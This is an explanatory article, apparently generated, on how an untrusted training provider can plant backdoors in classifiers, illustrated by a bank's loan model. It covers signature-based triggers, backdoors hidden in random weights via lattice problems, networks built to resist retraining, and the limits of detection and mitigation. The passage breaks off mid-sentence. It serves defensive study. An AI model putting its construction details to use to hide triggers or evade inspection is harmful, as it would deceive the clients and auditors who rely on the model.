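# Defending classifiers against backdoors inserted by an untrusted training process

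## Outsourced training and what the client can check

A backdoor in a classifier is a hidden property that lets anyone who knows a secret change the classifier's answer on inputs they choose. A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, one of a fixed set of labels. Many classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. Training sets those weights using labelled examples. It can take weeks on many processors, so many organisations hand the work to a provider or download a model that somebody else has trained.

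Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that a dishonest training provider can plant a backdoor in a classifier. They trained a classifier of US street signs to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it carried a particular sticker. Their backdoors reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%, so a customer who tested the network on such images would have had little reason to suspect it.

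### The bank and its loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that wants a classifier to decide whether to approve a loan, based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank outsources the training to a provider called Snoogle, then tests the classifier on labelled applications it has held back and finds that it does well.

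Snoogle can still illicitly charge applicants to learn how to alter a few digits of an application so that the bank's classifier is sure to approve it. Changing the least significant digits of the requested amount would be enough. For example, the classifier might reject a request for $25,000 but approve one for $25,013 (the figures are invented), and nobody at the bank would find either amount odd.

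Snoogle trains the model, possibly with bad intent, so it is an *untrusted trainer*. The bank is the *client*, which receives the model, can obtain some labelled examples it trusts, and has to defend itself.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a second example, in which a tax authority buys a model that screens filings for fraud. The developer might hide a list of favoured people in the model whose filings always pass. Or it might make any filing pass if the filer writes the address in a particular way, such as "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". Most of the theory concentrates on the second method because it lets the developer help any later customer, while the list helps only the people on it.

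### Definitions

Write $x$ for an application and $y$ for the right decision, $+1$ for approve and $-1$ for refuse. The *data distribution* $D$ gives the probability with which each pair $(x,y)$ turns up in the bank's business. The bank doesn't know $D$, but it can sample from it, for instance by pulling old applications whose outcome it knows. The *population loss* of a classifier $f$ is the probability that $f$ gets a random case wrong:

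$$L_D(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x) \neq y].$$

A classifier that is right 90% of the time has a population loss of 0.1.

An *adversarial example* is an input that the classifier mislabels even though it differs only slightly from one the classifier labels correctly. Honestly trained networks have them too, and anyone willing to spend the time can search for them.

A *backdoor*, in the formal definition that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use, consists of two procedures. The trainer runs the first in place of honest training. It outputs a classifier $\tilde f$ together with a *backdoor key*, the secret information that the attack needs. The second procedure takes an input $x$ and the key and computes a new input $x'$ such that

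$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde f(x') = -\tilde f(x).$$

$x'$ lies within a small distance $\gamma$ of $x$ and gets the opposite answer. The *trigger* is the input, or the change to an input, that activates the backdoor, such as the sticker on the stop sign or the altered digits in the loan amount. With the sticker, the key is little more than knowing which sticker to use, but Snoogle's key can be a cryptographic secret that it uses to compute a different change for each applicant.

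Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, a backdoored input requires a secret key to create. Backdoors would also threaten the client even if a training method provably left no adversarial examples, because a malicious trainer could deliver a model that looks exactly like that method's output but in which every input has a nearby trigger.

Definitions of a backdoor vary between papers, and some of the differences matter. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the broadest definition. Many different functions have low population loss, and they count any procedure that picks one of those functions with malicious intent as a backdoor, which includes the tax authority's hidden list. *Lecture 17* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes from a course at MIT, defines an undetectable backdoor by the adversary's ability to find an input *far* from $x$ that gets the *same* answer. This is nearly the reverse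 of what would harm the bank, which is an input near $x$ that gets a different answer.

### What the trainer controls

Gu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the client sends the trainer a training set and an architecture (the number, size and type of the network's layers), and the trainer sends back weights. The client then measures accuracy on held-out examples that the trainer has never seen, and accepts the model if the accuracy reaches a threshold.

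Between those two messages, the trainer can do anything, including adding examples with false labels, changing the settings of the learning algorithm, or skipping learning and writing weights into the file by hand. If the client specifies the architecture, the trainer has to fit the backdoor into the given layers. A client that is buying expertise as well as computing time may let the trainer choose the architecture, which allows the trainer to add components used only to recognise the trigger.

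The random numbers used in training are easier to overlook. Training usually starts from random weights, which somebody has to generate. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that for certain simple kinds of network, a malicious trainer can insert a backdoor by tampering only with the source of randomness, while running the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data.

A malicious trainer controls considerably more than a data poisoner, who slips bad examples into a training set but can influence the weights only through an honest training algorithm. *NNoculation* (2020) distinguishes poisoning, where the user trains the model and can search the whole training set, bad examples included, from backdooring, where the attacker trains the model and the user has only a small set of clean examples. Against a malicious trainer, a defence that works by finding suspicious training data may therefore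 have nothing to search.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defence from leading venues, found that the vast majority of defences had been tested only against older attacks in which the attacker controls training labels. Success against those attacks is weak evidence about Snoogle. Some newer work assumes the stronger attacker. *Plato's Form* (2026), which concerns language models, assumes a malicious training provider who controls the whole training pipeline and designs the attack with the defence in mind. *Training Witnesses* (2026) gives the trainer control of the training script, the data pipeline, memory and storage.

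*Training Witnesses* assumes a trainer with bounded computing power, who cannot forge digital signatures or break similar cryptographic tools. The trainer also cannot influence $D$ in the setting of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues. Snoogle can corrupt the model, but it cannot change which people apply for loans or which of them would repay, so the bank's own labelled examples stay trustworthy.

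### Access, and what "undetectable" means

A client with *black-box access* can only submit inputs and read the answers, like a bank that reaches its classifier through Snoogle's web service. A client with *white-box access* has the complete description of the model, including the architecture and every weight, as the bank would if Snoogle delivered the model as a file. Both terms describe only what the client can see. In either case, the attacker made the model and knows all of it.

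Whether a client can find a backdoor also depends on how much computation it can do. Theorists call an algorithm *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Reading each weight once is efficient because the running time is proportional to the number of weights. Trying every possible secret key is inefficient because each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 128-bit key has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, so a machine that tried a trillion per second would need about $10^{19}$ years to try them all.

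The last ingredient is *computational indistinguishability*. Take two sources of objects, for example honest training runs and malicious ones, and an algorithm $A$ that looks at one object and outputs 1 if it judges the object malicious. The advantage of $A$ is

$$\left|\Pr[A(\text{honest}) = 1] - \Pr[A(\text{malicious}) = 1]\right|.$$

If $A$ flags 70% of malicious models and 20% of honestly trained ones, its advantage is 0.5. An algorithm that ignores the model and flips a coin has advantage 0. Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm has only *negligible* advantage, which means that as the security parameter $n$ (for example, the key length) grows, the advantage eventually falls below each inverse power of $n$, such as $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or $1/n^3$.

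Sources can be very different and still be indistinguishable in this sense. For example, a pseudorandom generator might stretch a 128-bit seed into a million bits. It can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings, so almost all of them never appear. With unlimited time, anyone could try every seed to check whether the generator can produce a given string. But if the generator is good, no efficient test can distinguish its output from a million fair coin flips.

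A backdoor is *undetectable* for a given kind of access if, with that access, the models that the malicious procedure returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that a specified honest training algorithm returns. The kind of access must be specified because a backdoor that no efficient black-box test can detect may still be obvious to anyone who inspects the model file. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can plant black-box undetectable backdoors in any classifier and white-box undetectable ones in some.

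### What an accuracy test shows

The bank's obvious check is to run the classifier on $n$ fresh labelled examples and count the mistakes. This gives a good estimate of the population loss. Because each example is independently right or wrong, the share of mistakes has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With $n = 1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, this is at most $\varepsilon/2$, so the measured share lies within $\varepsilon$ of the population loss about 95% of the time. To know the loss to within one percentage point, the bank needs around 10,000 examples.

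That calculation doesn't depend on the model's size or Snoogle's honesty. The bank only has to draw its examples at random from $D$ and keep them away from the trainer, who could otherwise build a model that memorises the test. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues rely on this test because their defences need a model with low loss, which the client can confirm with little effort and without trusting the trainer. The test also catches crude attacks. For example, a validation set would immediately expose an earlier attack on collaborative learning, cited by Gu and colleagues, that poisoned 10% of the training data and made the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time.

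Now suppose that Snoogle's backdoor alters the answer on one input in a million, measured by how often such inputs occur in ordinary business. The chance that none of 10,000 random tests lands on an altered input is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.01} \approx 0.99.$$

To have a 95% chance of hitting even one, the bank would need about 3 million labelled examples.

Even if the bank's test includes altered inputs, the bank may not notice them. A classifier that is right 90% of the time makes about 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 tests, and chance alone moves that count up or down by 30 or so. If the backdoor alters one input in a thousand, the test includes about ten altered inputs, which add at most ten mistakes, well within the noise. The bank can't pick out those mistakes individually either, because they look like any others and it has no honest copy of the model to compare with.

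The rarity that hides the backdoor during testing does not protect the bank afterwards. Loss is an average over $D$, and as Vafa (2026) notes in the lecture slides *Backdoors in ML*, accuracy gives no information about the worst case. Snoogle's customers send altered applications on purpose rather than drawing them from $D$, so an input that would appear once in a million ordinary applications appears whenever somebody has paid for it.

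The bank could also test how its classifier responds to small changes in an application. But a random change is very unlikely to trigger a backdoor, and no efficient search does better against the strongest backdoors.

### Three tasks and three moments

People use the word "defence" for at least three different jobs.

*Model detection* means deciding whether a delivered model contains a backdoor, without being given a particular input to check. The bank faces this task when it decides whether to accept Snoogle's model. Undetectability, as defined above, refers to this task.

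*Input detection* means deciding white a given input activates a backdoor. When an application for $25,013 arrives, for example, the bank checks whether that application is a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task because model detection can be impossible. In the paper's formal version, the defender receives either an honest model with a random input or a backdoored model with its trigger, and has to tell which. The backdoored model may differ from the honest one on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

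*Mitigation* means producing answers that no backdoor controls, whether or not the model contains one. The bank wants a decision on each loan that Snoogle could not have steered, and it no longer needs to know whether Snoogle cheated. *Global mitigation* produces a whole clean model, while *local mitigation* produces a clean answer for one input, which can take much less work. The bank could always discard Snoogle's model and train its own, so a mitigation method is useful only if it takes far fewer resources than that.

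If model detection succeeds, the bank has grounds to refuse payment but has no classifier. If input detection succeeds, it has a reason to send one application to a human. If mitigation succeeds, it gets a usable decision but may never learn whether Snoogle was honest. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) prove in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification. However, they assume an honest trainer who defends its own model, so their result doesn't settle whether the tasks are equivalent when the trainer is untrusted.

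The tasks also belong to different moments in the client's work.

| When the client acts | What it has to work with | What it can attempt |
|---|---|---|
| During training | The trainer's cooperation | Make the trainer prove that it trained honestly |
| On delivery | The model and some trusted examples | Accuracy tests, model detection, global mitigation |
| At each use | The model and one input | Input detection, local mitigation |

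Only checks during training offer a chance to keep the backdoor out altogether, and they require a trainer who agrees to be checked and an agreed training procedure to check against. A bank that hired Snoogle for its expertise may not have such a procedure. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses "training-time defence" for an easier situation, in which the defender trains the model but someone else may have poisoned the data. The bank gave up control of training when it outsourced the work. A client who downloads a finished model from a public repository can act only on delivery and at each use.

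## Backdoors that testing the model's behaviour cannot find

An accuracy test misses rare triggers, and a test that searches for suspicious inputs instead of drawing them at random can fail too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues build a backdoor from digital signatures, which phones and computers use to check that a software update comes from its maker. No efficient test of either kind can find this backdoor if the bank has only black-box access to the model.

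### A secret checksum

A simpler design without cryptography illustrates most of the idea. A loan application is represented as a long string of bits, which Snoogle divides into $n$ groups. Snoogle also picks a random secret string $v$ of $n$ bits, one for each group. It then adds a small circuit to the classifier that counts the 1s in each group and checks whether the count is odd where $v$ has a 1 and even where $v$ has a 0. If all $n$ groups match, the circuit overrides the classifier and gives the answer specified by one designated bit of the application. Otherwise, the classifier answers as usual.

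Anyone who knows $v$ and the grouping can make an application pass by flipping at most one bit per group, plus the designated bit. For someone who doesn't know $v$, a given application passes with probability $2^{-n}$, and each failed attempt rules out only one possible value of $v$, so $q$ attempts succeed with probability at most $q/2^n$. For $n = 128$ and a trillion attempts, that is about 3 in $10^{27}$. Black-box testing therefore has almost no chance of finding even this crude backdoor, and this bound doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

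But the secret $v$ is easy to discover. Anyone who reads the model file can find it and use the backdoor. An applicant who knows the grouping can work out $v$ from the odd and even counts in a single triggered application. Snoogle's first customer could therefore sell use of the backdoor to others.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature scheme consists of three procedures. The first generates a secret *signing key* and a public *verification key*. The second uses the signing key to compute a signature, a string of bits, for a given message. The third uses the verification key to accept or reject a message and its signature.

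The scheme is *unforgeable* if no efficient algorithm that has only the verification key can produce a valid signature for a new message, except with negligible probability. This must hold even if the forger can first ask the owner to sign any number of other messages. The backdoor needs strong unforgeability, under which finding a second valid signature for a message the owner has already signed also counts as a forgery.

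Let $f$ be the honestly trained classifier. Snoogle splits each application into three parts $(w, b, s)$, where $s$ is as long as a signature, $b$ is a single bit, and $w$ is everything else. The backdoored classifier is

$$\tilde f(w,b,s) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,b) \text{ and } b=1,\\ -1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,b) \text{ and } b=0,\\ f(w,b,s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

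The model contains the verification key, and the signing key is the backdoor key. To get a loan approved, Snoogle leaves $w$ alone, sets $b = 1$, signs $(w,b)$ and writes the signature into $s$. If signatures are $n$ bits long, this changes at most $n+1$ bits. The change is inconspicuous if it affects only details that nobody looks at, such as the last digits of an amount or the faintest shade differences in a photograph.

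### Why finding a difference means forging a signature

Suppose that an analyst at the bank had an efficient procedure $A$ that could find an input on which $\tilde f$ and $f$ give different answers. Anyone could then use $A$ to forge signatures:

1. Take a verification key whose signing key you don't know.
2. Train an honest classifier $f$ and attach the signature check to get $\tilde f$. This step needs only the verification key.
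3. Run $A$ on $\tilde f$ until it returns an input $(w,b,s)$ on which the two classifiers differ.
4. They can differ only where the check accepts, so $s$ is a valid signature of $(w,b)$. You have forged it.

If the signature scheme is unforgeable, $A$ can therefore succeed only with negligible probability. The argument holds even if $A$ reads all of $\tilde f$, because the model contains nothing secret.

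The bank might ask only whether the model has a backdoor, without asking for an input that triggers it. Consider a test that submits $q$ inputs and then decides. If none of them carries a valid signature, the model's outputs all match those of $f$, so the test reaches the same verdict as it would for $f$. Its advantage is therefore at most the probability that one of its inputs carries a valid signature. A forger could find a valid signature by running the same test and checking each input with the verification key, so that probability is negligible too. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable.

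Because signatures are hard to forge, ordinary applications almost never carry a valid one by chance. If one in a million did, a forger could find one by searching a few million old applications. The population losses of $f$ and $\tilde f$ therefore differ by a negligible amount, and comparing error rates between groups of customers won't reveal the backdoor either. An automated search for adversarial examples may find some that $f$ already had, but it won't find the ones that Snoogle planted.

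All of this assumes that *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Any one-way function is enough to build an unforgeable signature scheme. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) calls the existence of one-way functions the minimal cryptographic assumption. The bank can hardly plan on this assumption being false, because then nobody could build secure digital signatures, including those that protect the bank's own payments.

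### Triggers that nobody can copy

Anyone who sees the sticker on the stop sign can trigger that backdoor with another sticker. The signature backdoor prevents such reuse because the signature covers $w$, which includes the applicant's name and income. A customer who has bought a triggered application therefore can't transfer its signature to a neighbour's application.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this property *non-replicability*. In their definition, an attacker has the backdoored model and can request triggered versions of as many inputs as it likes. It must then produce two inputs that are close together but get different answers, and the altered one must not be among the triggered inputs it received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every such attacker, there is another that has the model but sees no triggered inputs and does almost as well. The definition doesn't require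 that such pairs be impossible to find, because $f$ may have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find.

The proof builds the second attacker from the first. The second attacker generates its own pair of keys, puts the verification key into the model, and runs the first attacker on this altered model. Because it holds the matching signing key, it can supply any triggered input the first attacker requests. The first attacker's final output can't rely on a new signature, because that would be a forgery. It must be an ordinary adversarial example of $f$, so it also works on the model that Snoogle delivered.

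Non-replicability protects Snoogle's business and limits what the bank can learn from an incident. Even if investigators seize a thousand triggered applications, they can't use them to generate more and measure how the backdoor works on other customers' applications.

### Room for the signature

The proof requires inputs with more bits than the signature, and a short loan form may not have enough. The last three digits of a loan amount hold about 10 bits, so the bank could easily forge a signature stored there by trying all 1,000 combinations. Snoogle would need many more inconspicuous bits, for instance in a scanned document attached to the application.

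Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, attached a signature check to standard image classifiers and hid the signatures in the lowest bits of the pixel values. One of their signature schemes produces 512 bits, which fit into the 3,072 values of a small colour CIFAR-10 image. The other, designed to withstand quantum computers, produces 2,420 bytes and fits only into larger images. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored classifier's accuracy was 92.29% on images without a valid signature, compared with 92.26% for the clean model on ordinary images. With a valid signature, its accuracy fell to 0.80%. A single wrong pixel was enough to stop the trigger from working, although Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that a trainer can make the design less brittle with error-correcting codes.

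The implementation also shows how a practical backdoor can fall short of the theorem. Ngo and colleagues sign only a short text and the image's true label, so the signature isn't tied to the rest of the image. Someone who obtained one triggered image and knew where the hidden bits were could apparently copy them into another image, which non-replicability is supposed to rule out. Response time could also reveal the backdoor, because the program has to look for a signature in every image it receives. With the longer signatures, decoding took up to 25.8 times as long as ordinary classification. The theorem assumes a tester who sees only the answers, but a real client can also measure how long they take.

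### What a reader of the model file can see

The proof doesn't cover hiding the signature check, and the basic design does nothing to hide it. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (2023), Kim says the check might be just a piece of Python code next to the network that makes it behave differently when the trigger appears. A bank that has the model file and someone able to read it could find that code. The bank still couldn't produce a triggered application, because the file contains only the verification key, but it could delete the check and refuse to pay Snoogle.

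Snoogle can make the check harder to spot by building it out of network units. Any such check can run alongside the existing layers, so a network that is already deep enough needs no extra depth. For one signature scheme, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a version with only four layers, some of which use sine functions. They expect it to look more like a naturally trained network, but they could not prove that it is undetectable to someone who reads the weights. A bank that specified the architecture would also have reason to ask what the extra units are for. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes how to hide the check by cryptographically scrambling the whole network. In general, though, the signature backdoor is undetectable only to a client with black-box access.

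### Whether more training removes it

A bank that has the weights but can't interpret them might train the model a little further on its own trusted examples, hoping to disrupt any backdoor for much less than the cost of full training. The usual method is *gradient descent*. For each weight, the computer works out how fast the loss $\ell$ would change if that weight alone changed slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, $\nabla \ell(\mathbf{w})$, and each training step replaces the weights $\mathbf{w}$ with

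$$\mathbf{w} - \eta \nabla \ell(\mathbf{w}),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the gradient is zero, the step changes nothing, and neither does any later step.

Most natural versions of the signature check survive this training. The bank can't produce a valid signature, so the check rejects every example in the bank's training data. If the check ends in a unit that outputs 0 whenever it rejects, small changes to the check's weights don't change that output, so the gradient for those weights is zero. Training may change the rest of the classifier, but it leaves the check unchanged, and the check still overrides the classifier's answer when an input has a valid signature.

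Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove, more generally, that any network $N$ of depth $d$ can be rewritten as a network $N'$ of depth $d+1$ that is only a constant factor larger, gives the same answer on every input, and has zero gradient for every loss function. They call such a network *persistent*.

The construction uses the simplest form of error correction, which is to send a message three times and take a majority vote. $N'$ contains three copies of $N$, each of which outputs 0 or 1, and a new final unit that returns 1 if the sum of their outputs is at least $3/2$. Changing a weight in one copy changes at most one vote, and the other two still decide the result. If the changed weight is in the final unit, the three copies still agree, so their outputs sum to 0 or 3. The threshold can therefore move anywhere between 0 and 3 without affecting the answer, and the weight on each vote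 has similar slack. Since a small change to any single weight leaves the output the same, every entry of the gradient is zero.

This obstacle is weaker for the bank than it sounds. The proof uses units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, and the output of a network made only of such units already has zero gradient at almost every setting of its weights. Engineers avoid these units for that reason when they train by gradient descent. If the bank tried to train $N'$, it would see that the weights did not change, which is itself suspicious. Training requires access to the weights, so the bank could also inspect the network, find three identical copies, and keep only one. That would remove the majority vote, though a signature check inside the remaining copy could still resist training for the reason given above.

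The theorem also covers only losses that depend on the weights through the network's answers. Many training methods add a penalty for large weights, and the gradient of that penalty is generally not zero. The theorem does not cover changes to many weights at once, because errors in two copies can outvote the third. Pruning, which removes units that seem to contribute little, might delete the signature check because the check never fires on ordinary inputs.

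Retraining from new random weights certainly removes the check, but the bank must then pay for the training it wanted to avoid. It could use Snoogle's model as a teacher and train a new network to imitate its answers, a method called *distillation*. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that distillation removes a watermark they built on the same design. This is because, by the undetectability proof, the teacher's answer on any input the bank can produce is almost certainly the honest classifier's answer, so the new network is not trained on examples of the backdoor at work. The new network may still copy any other faults in $f$.

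Backdoors from poisoned data can be easier to train away. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that, under smoothness assumptions on the loss, further training on clean data brings a poisoned model close to the one clean data alone would have produced. Those assumptions give gradient descent a slope to follow, but Snoogle can write a network that has none. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who reads the weights can survive further training. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) reports a working version of one such backdoor, but its experiments did not include further training.

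## Backdoors that inspecting the weights cannot find

A bank that reads the model file can spot Snoogle's signature check, because the check is an extra component that an honest classifier would not have. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also built a backdoor that adds no component. To insert it, Snoogle uses the architecture, training data and training algorithm that the bank asked for, and the finished weights look like ones honest training could have produced. The proof covers only a simple kind of network. Later papers extend the result to deeper networks, but with unusual architectures or weaker guarantees.

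### A classifier made of random waves

The network uses *random Fourier features*, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. The network has a single hidden layer of $m$ units, and unit $i$ computes the feature

$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big).$$

The inner product $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ multiplies each entry of $g_i$ by the matching entry of $x$ and adds up the results. As $x$ changes, the feature rises and falls like a wave. The vector $g_i$ sets the wave's direction and the spacing of its crests, and $b_i$ shifts the crests along. The classifier adds up the waves with weights $w_i$ and reports the sign of the total:

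$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws every entry of every $g_i$ independently from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and draws each $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training then sets only the output weights $w_i$, and can use any method for fitting a linear classifier, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

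### A direction that flips every wave

Snoogle first picks a secret vector $s$, the backdoor key. It then draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks normal but makes $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ fall almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers, such as 3.5 or −1.5. It does everything else honestly.

To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle adds $s$ to the input. If $\langle g_i, s\rangle = k + \tfrac12$ for a whole number $k$, then

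$$\phi_i(x+s) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle + b_i) + (2k+1)\pi\big) = -\phi_i(x),$$

because shifting a cosine by an odd multiple of $\pi$ reverses its sign. Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too. Suppose that there are two features with values 0.6 and −0.3 and weights 2 and 1. The total is $1.2 - 0.3 = 0.9$, and the bank approves the loan. After Snoogle adds $s$, the total is −0.9 and the bank refuses it. The same step turns a refusal into an approval. It works whatever output weights training happens to choose, so Snoogle does not have to interfere with them.

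The inner products are only close to half-integers, so the new total is slightly off. If the weight vector has length 1 and each feature is off by at most $\epsilon$, the total is off by at most $\sqrt{m}\,\epsilon$. The proof therefore assumes that training leaves every total slightly away from zero. For inputs on the boundary between approval and refusal, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that Snoogle could use an ordinary search for adversarial examples instead.

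Snoogle can also choose a key that leaves most of the input unchanged. For any constant $c$, the key can have only $d^{1/c}$ nonzero entries and a length of $2d^{1/2c}$. With a million input values and $c = 2$, the trigger changes 1,000 of them, by about 2 each. A larger $c$ makes the trigger less conspicuous, but the security proof then relies on a hard problem with only as many dimensions as the key has nonzero entries, so it gives little assurance that a trigger changing only ten values would stay hidden.

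### Why a detector would solve a lattice problem

The bank has all the $g_i$ in the model file, so it might look for a direction along which they bunch up. Suppose the key $s$ has 2,500 entries, all nonzero, and a length of $2\sqrt{2{,}500} = 100$. Measured along the direction of $s$, the $g_i$ lie in thin layers spaced 0.01 apart, whereas honestly sampled vectors would follow a smooth bell curve. Researchers call this layered distribution *Gaussian pancakes*. Anyone who knows $s$ can see the layers. If an analyst's guess at the direction is off by more than about half a degree, the layers blur together and match the bell curve. In 2,500 dimensions, the chance that a random guess comes that close is less than 1 in $10^{4{,}000}$.

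A cleverer search might exist, and the argument against one relies on a problem called *Continuous Learning With Errors*. The solver receives many pairs $(y, z)$. Each $y$ is a vector of independent normal numbers, and $z$ lies between 0 and 1. Either every $z$ is uniformly random, or every $z$ satisfies

$$z = \gamma\langle y, u\rangle + e \pmod 1,$$

where $u$ is a secret direction, $\gamma$ is a known scale of at least $2\sqrt d$, $e$ is a little random noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to say which case it is in. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that this is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. A lattice is the grid of points that results from adding whole-number multiples of a few given vectors, and the encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the same family of problems.

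To get from there to Snoogle's features, keep only the pairs whose $z$ is close to ½ and throw the $z$ away. If the $z$ were random, the remaining $y$ are ordinary normal vectors. If they followed the formula, the remaining $y$ are pancakes with key $s = \gamma u$. Now suppose that the bank had an efficient detector for backdoored models. Anyone could use it as follows:

1. Take the $m$ vectors, without knowing which kind they are, and use them as $g_1, \dots, g_m$.
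2. Draw the $b_i$ honestly and train the output weights on the bank's data in the usual way.
3. Hand the finished model to the detector.
4. If the detector reports a backdoor, answer "pancakes". Otherwise answer "normal".

The second step produces exactly what an honest trainer would deliver if the vectors are normal, and exactly what Snoogle would deliver if they are pancakes. The detector's advantage in spotting backdoors is therefore also its advantage in solving the lattice-based problem, so it must be negligible if that problem is hard. This holds even if the detector also gets the training data, because whoever runs the four steps has that data too. The result also covers methods that look for unusual directions in the spread of the data, as several practical detectors do.

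With unlimited time, an analyst could try every direction and find the layers. This backdoor is undetectable only in the computational sense.

### Tampering with nothing but the random numbers

Snoogle cheats before training begins, when it chooses the $g_i$ and $b_i$. If it gave these to the bank as its "random numbers", the bank could rerun the training on its own data and get exactly the same weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that the backdoor stays undetectable even after the trainer reveals its randomness. A proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data therefore gives little assurance unless somebody also vouches for the random numbers.

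This backdoor has a weakness that the signature backdoor does not. Every triggered input is the original plus the same vector, so anyone who gets one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover $s$, then trigger the backdoor on any application. The bank can also use such a pair to compute $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ for every unit. If all the results are close to half-integers, it has proof against Snoogle, because no honest trainer could have produced that pattern by accident. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether any natural training method allows a backdoor that is both hidden from someone who inspects the weights and impossible to copy from examples.

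They also sketch a version for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The honest network has hidden weights $g_i$ drawn from the normal distribution. It averages the outputs of all the units and approves if the average exceeds a threshold. Snoogle draws the $g_i$ with slightly more variance along one secret direction $v$ that has few nonzero entries. Adding a multiple of $v$ to an application spreads out the units' inputs, which raises the average output and pushes it over the threshold. The trigger can only turn a refusal into an approval, which is what Snoogle's customers pay for. Telling the two kinds of weights apart is the *sparse PCA* problem, named after principal component analysis, the standard method for finding directions of high variance. This problem is hard if, as is widely believed, no efficient algorithm can find a modest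 group of mutually connected points planted in a large random network. In the ReLU network, though, the average output depends mostly on the length of the input vector, so an applicant without the key could also raise it by scaling up the vector.

Both constructions have one hidden layer whose weights never change after the random draw, whereas engineers usually train every layer.

### Deep networks that no test can tell apart

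In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor for deep networks that stays hidden even from a client with unlimited computing power. They measure how well the backdoor is hidden using the *total variation distance* between honest and backdoored models. This distance is the largest advantage any test can have in telling the two apart, however long it runs. If the distance is small, the backdoor is *statistically undetectable*.

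The network has to meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns of independent normal numbers, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The layer compresses $n$ input values into $m$ and stays frozen during training.
- The remaining layers may be trained freely, as long as they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Two different outputs of the first layer must stay distinguishable all the way through.
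- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Each constraint has precedents. Random compressing matrices are a standard way to shrink data while roughly preserving the distances between points, and some engineers limit how much a network stretches distances to make it more robust.

The key is a random vector $z$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. Snoogle draws each row of $A$ from the normal distribution, but on the condition that its inner product with $z$ is nearly zero. Then $Az$ is nearly zero as well, so

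$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax.$$

The first layer therefore gives almost the same result for $x$ and $x + z$, and the later layers can't separate them again. Snoogle can add $z$ to any input and barely change the network's output.

This is hard to spot because honest matrices have such vectors too. There are $2^n$ possible choices of $z$, and when $n$ is much larger than $m$, an honest $A$ maps many of them close to zero. Nobody knows an efficient way to find one. Snoogle's method changes only how likely each matrix is to appear, so that a matrix with twice as many suitable vectors is twice as likely. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of suitable vectors barely varies from one matrix to the next, so the honest and backdoored distributions nearly coincide. A backdoored model of this kind has the same sort of weakness as an honestly trained one, but the malicious trainer knows where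 it is.

### How small the distance really is

The distance between honest and backdoored models is at most of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound shrinks only as the first layer compresses its input more. Reducing $\sqrt{m/n}$ to 0.01 would require 10,000-fold compression, which would leave about 15 numbers to represent a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph.

The bound can't be improved much either, because Bogdanov and colleagues give a quick test that nearly reaches it. The test squares every entry of $A$ and adds up the squares. For an honest matrix, the sum averages $mn$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2mn}$. In a backdoored matrix, each row has lost nearly all of its component along $z$, which lowers the average by about $m$, or

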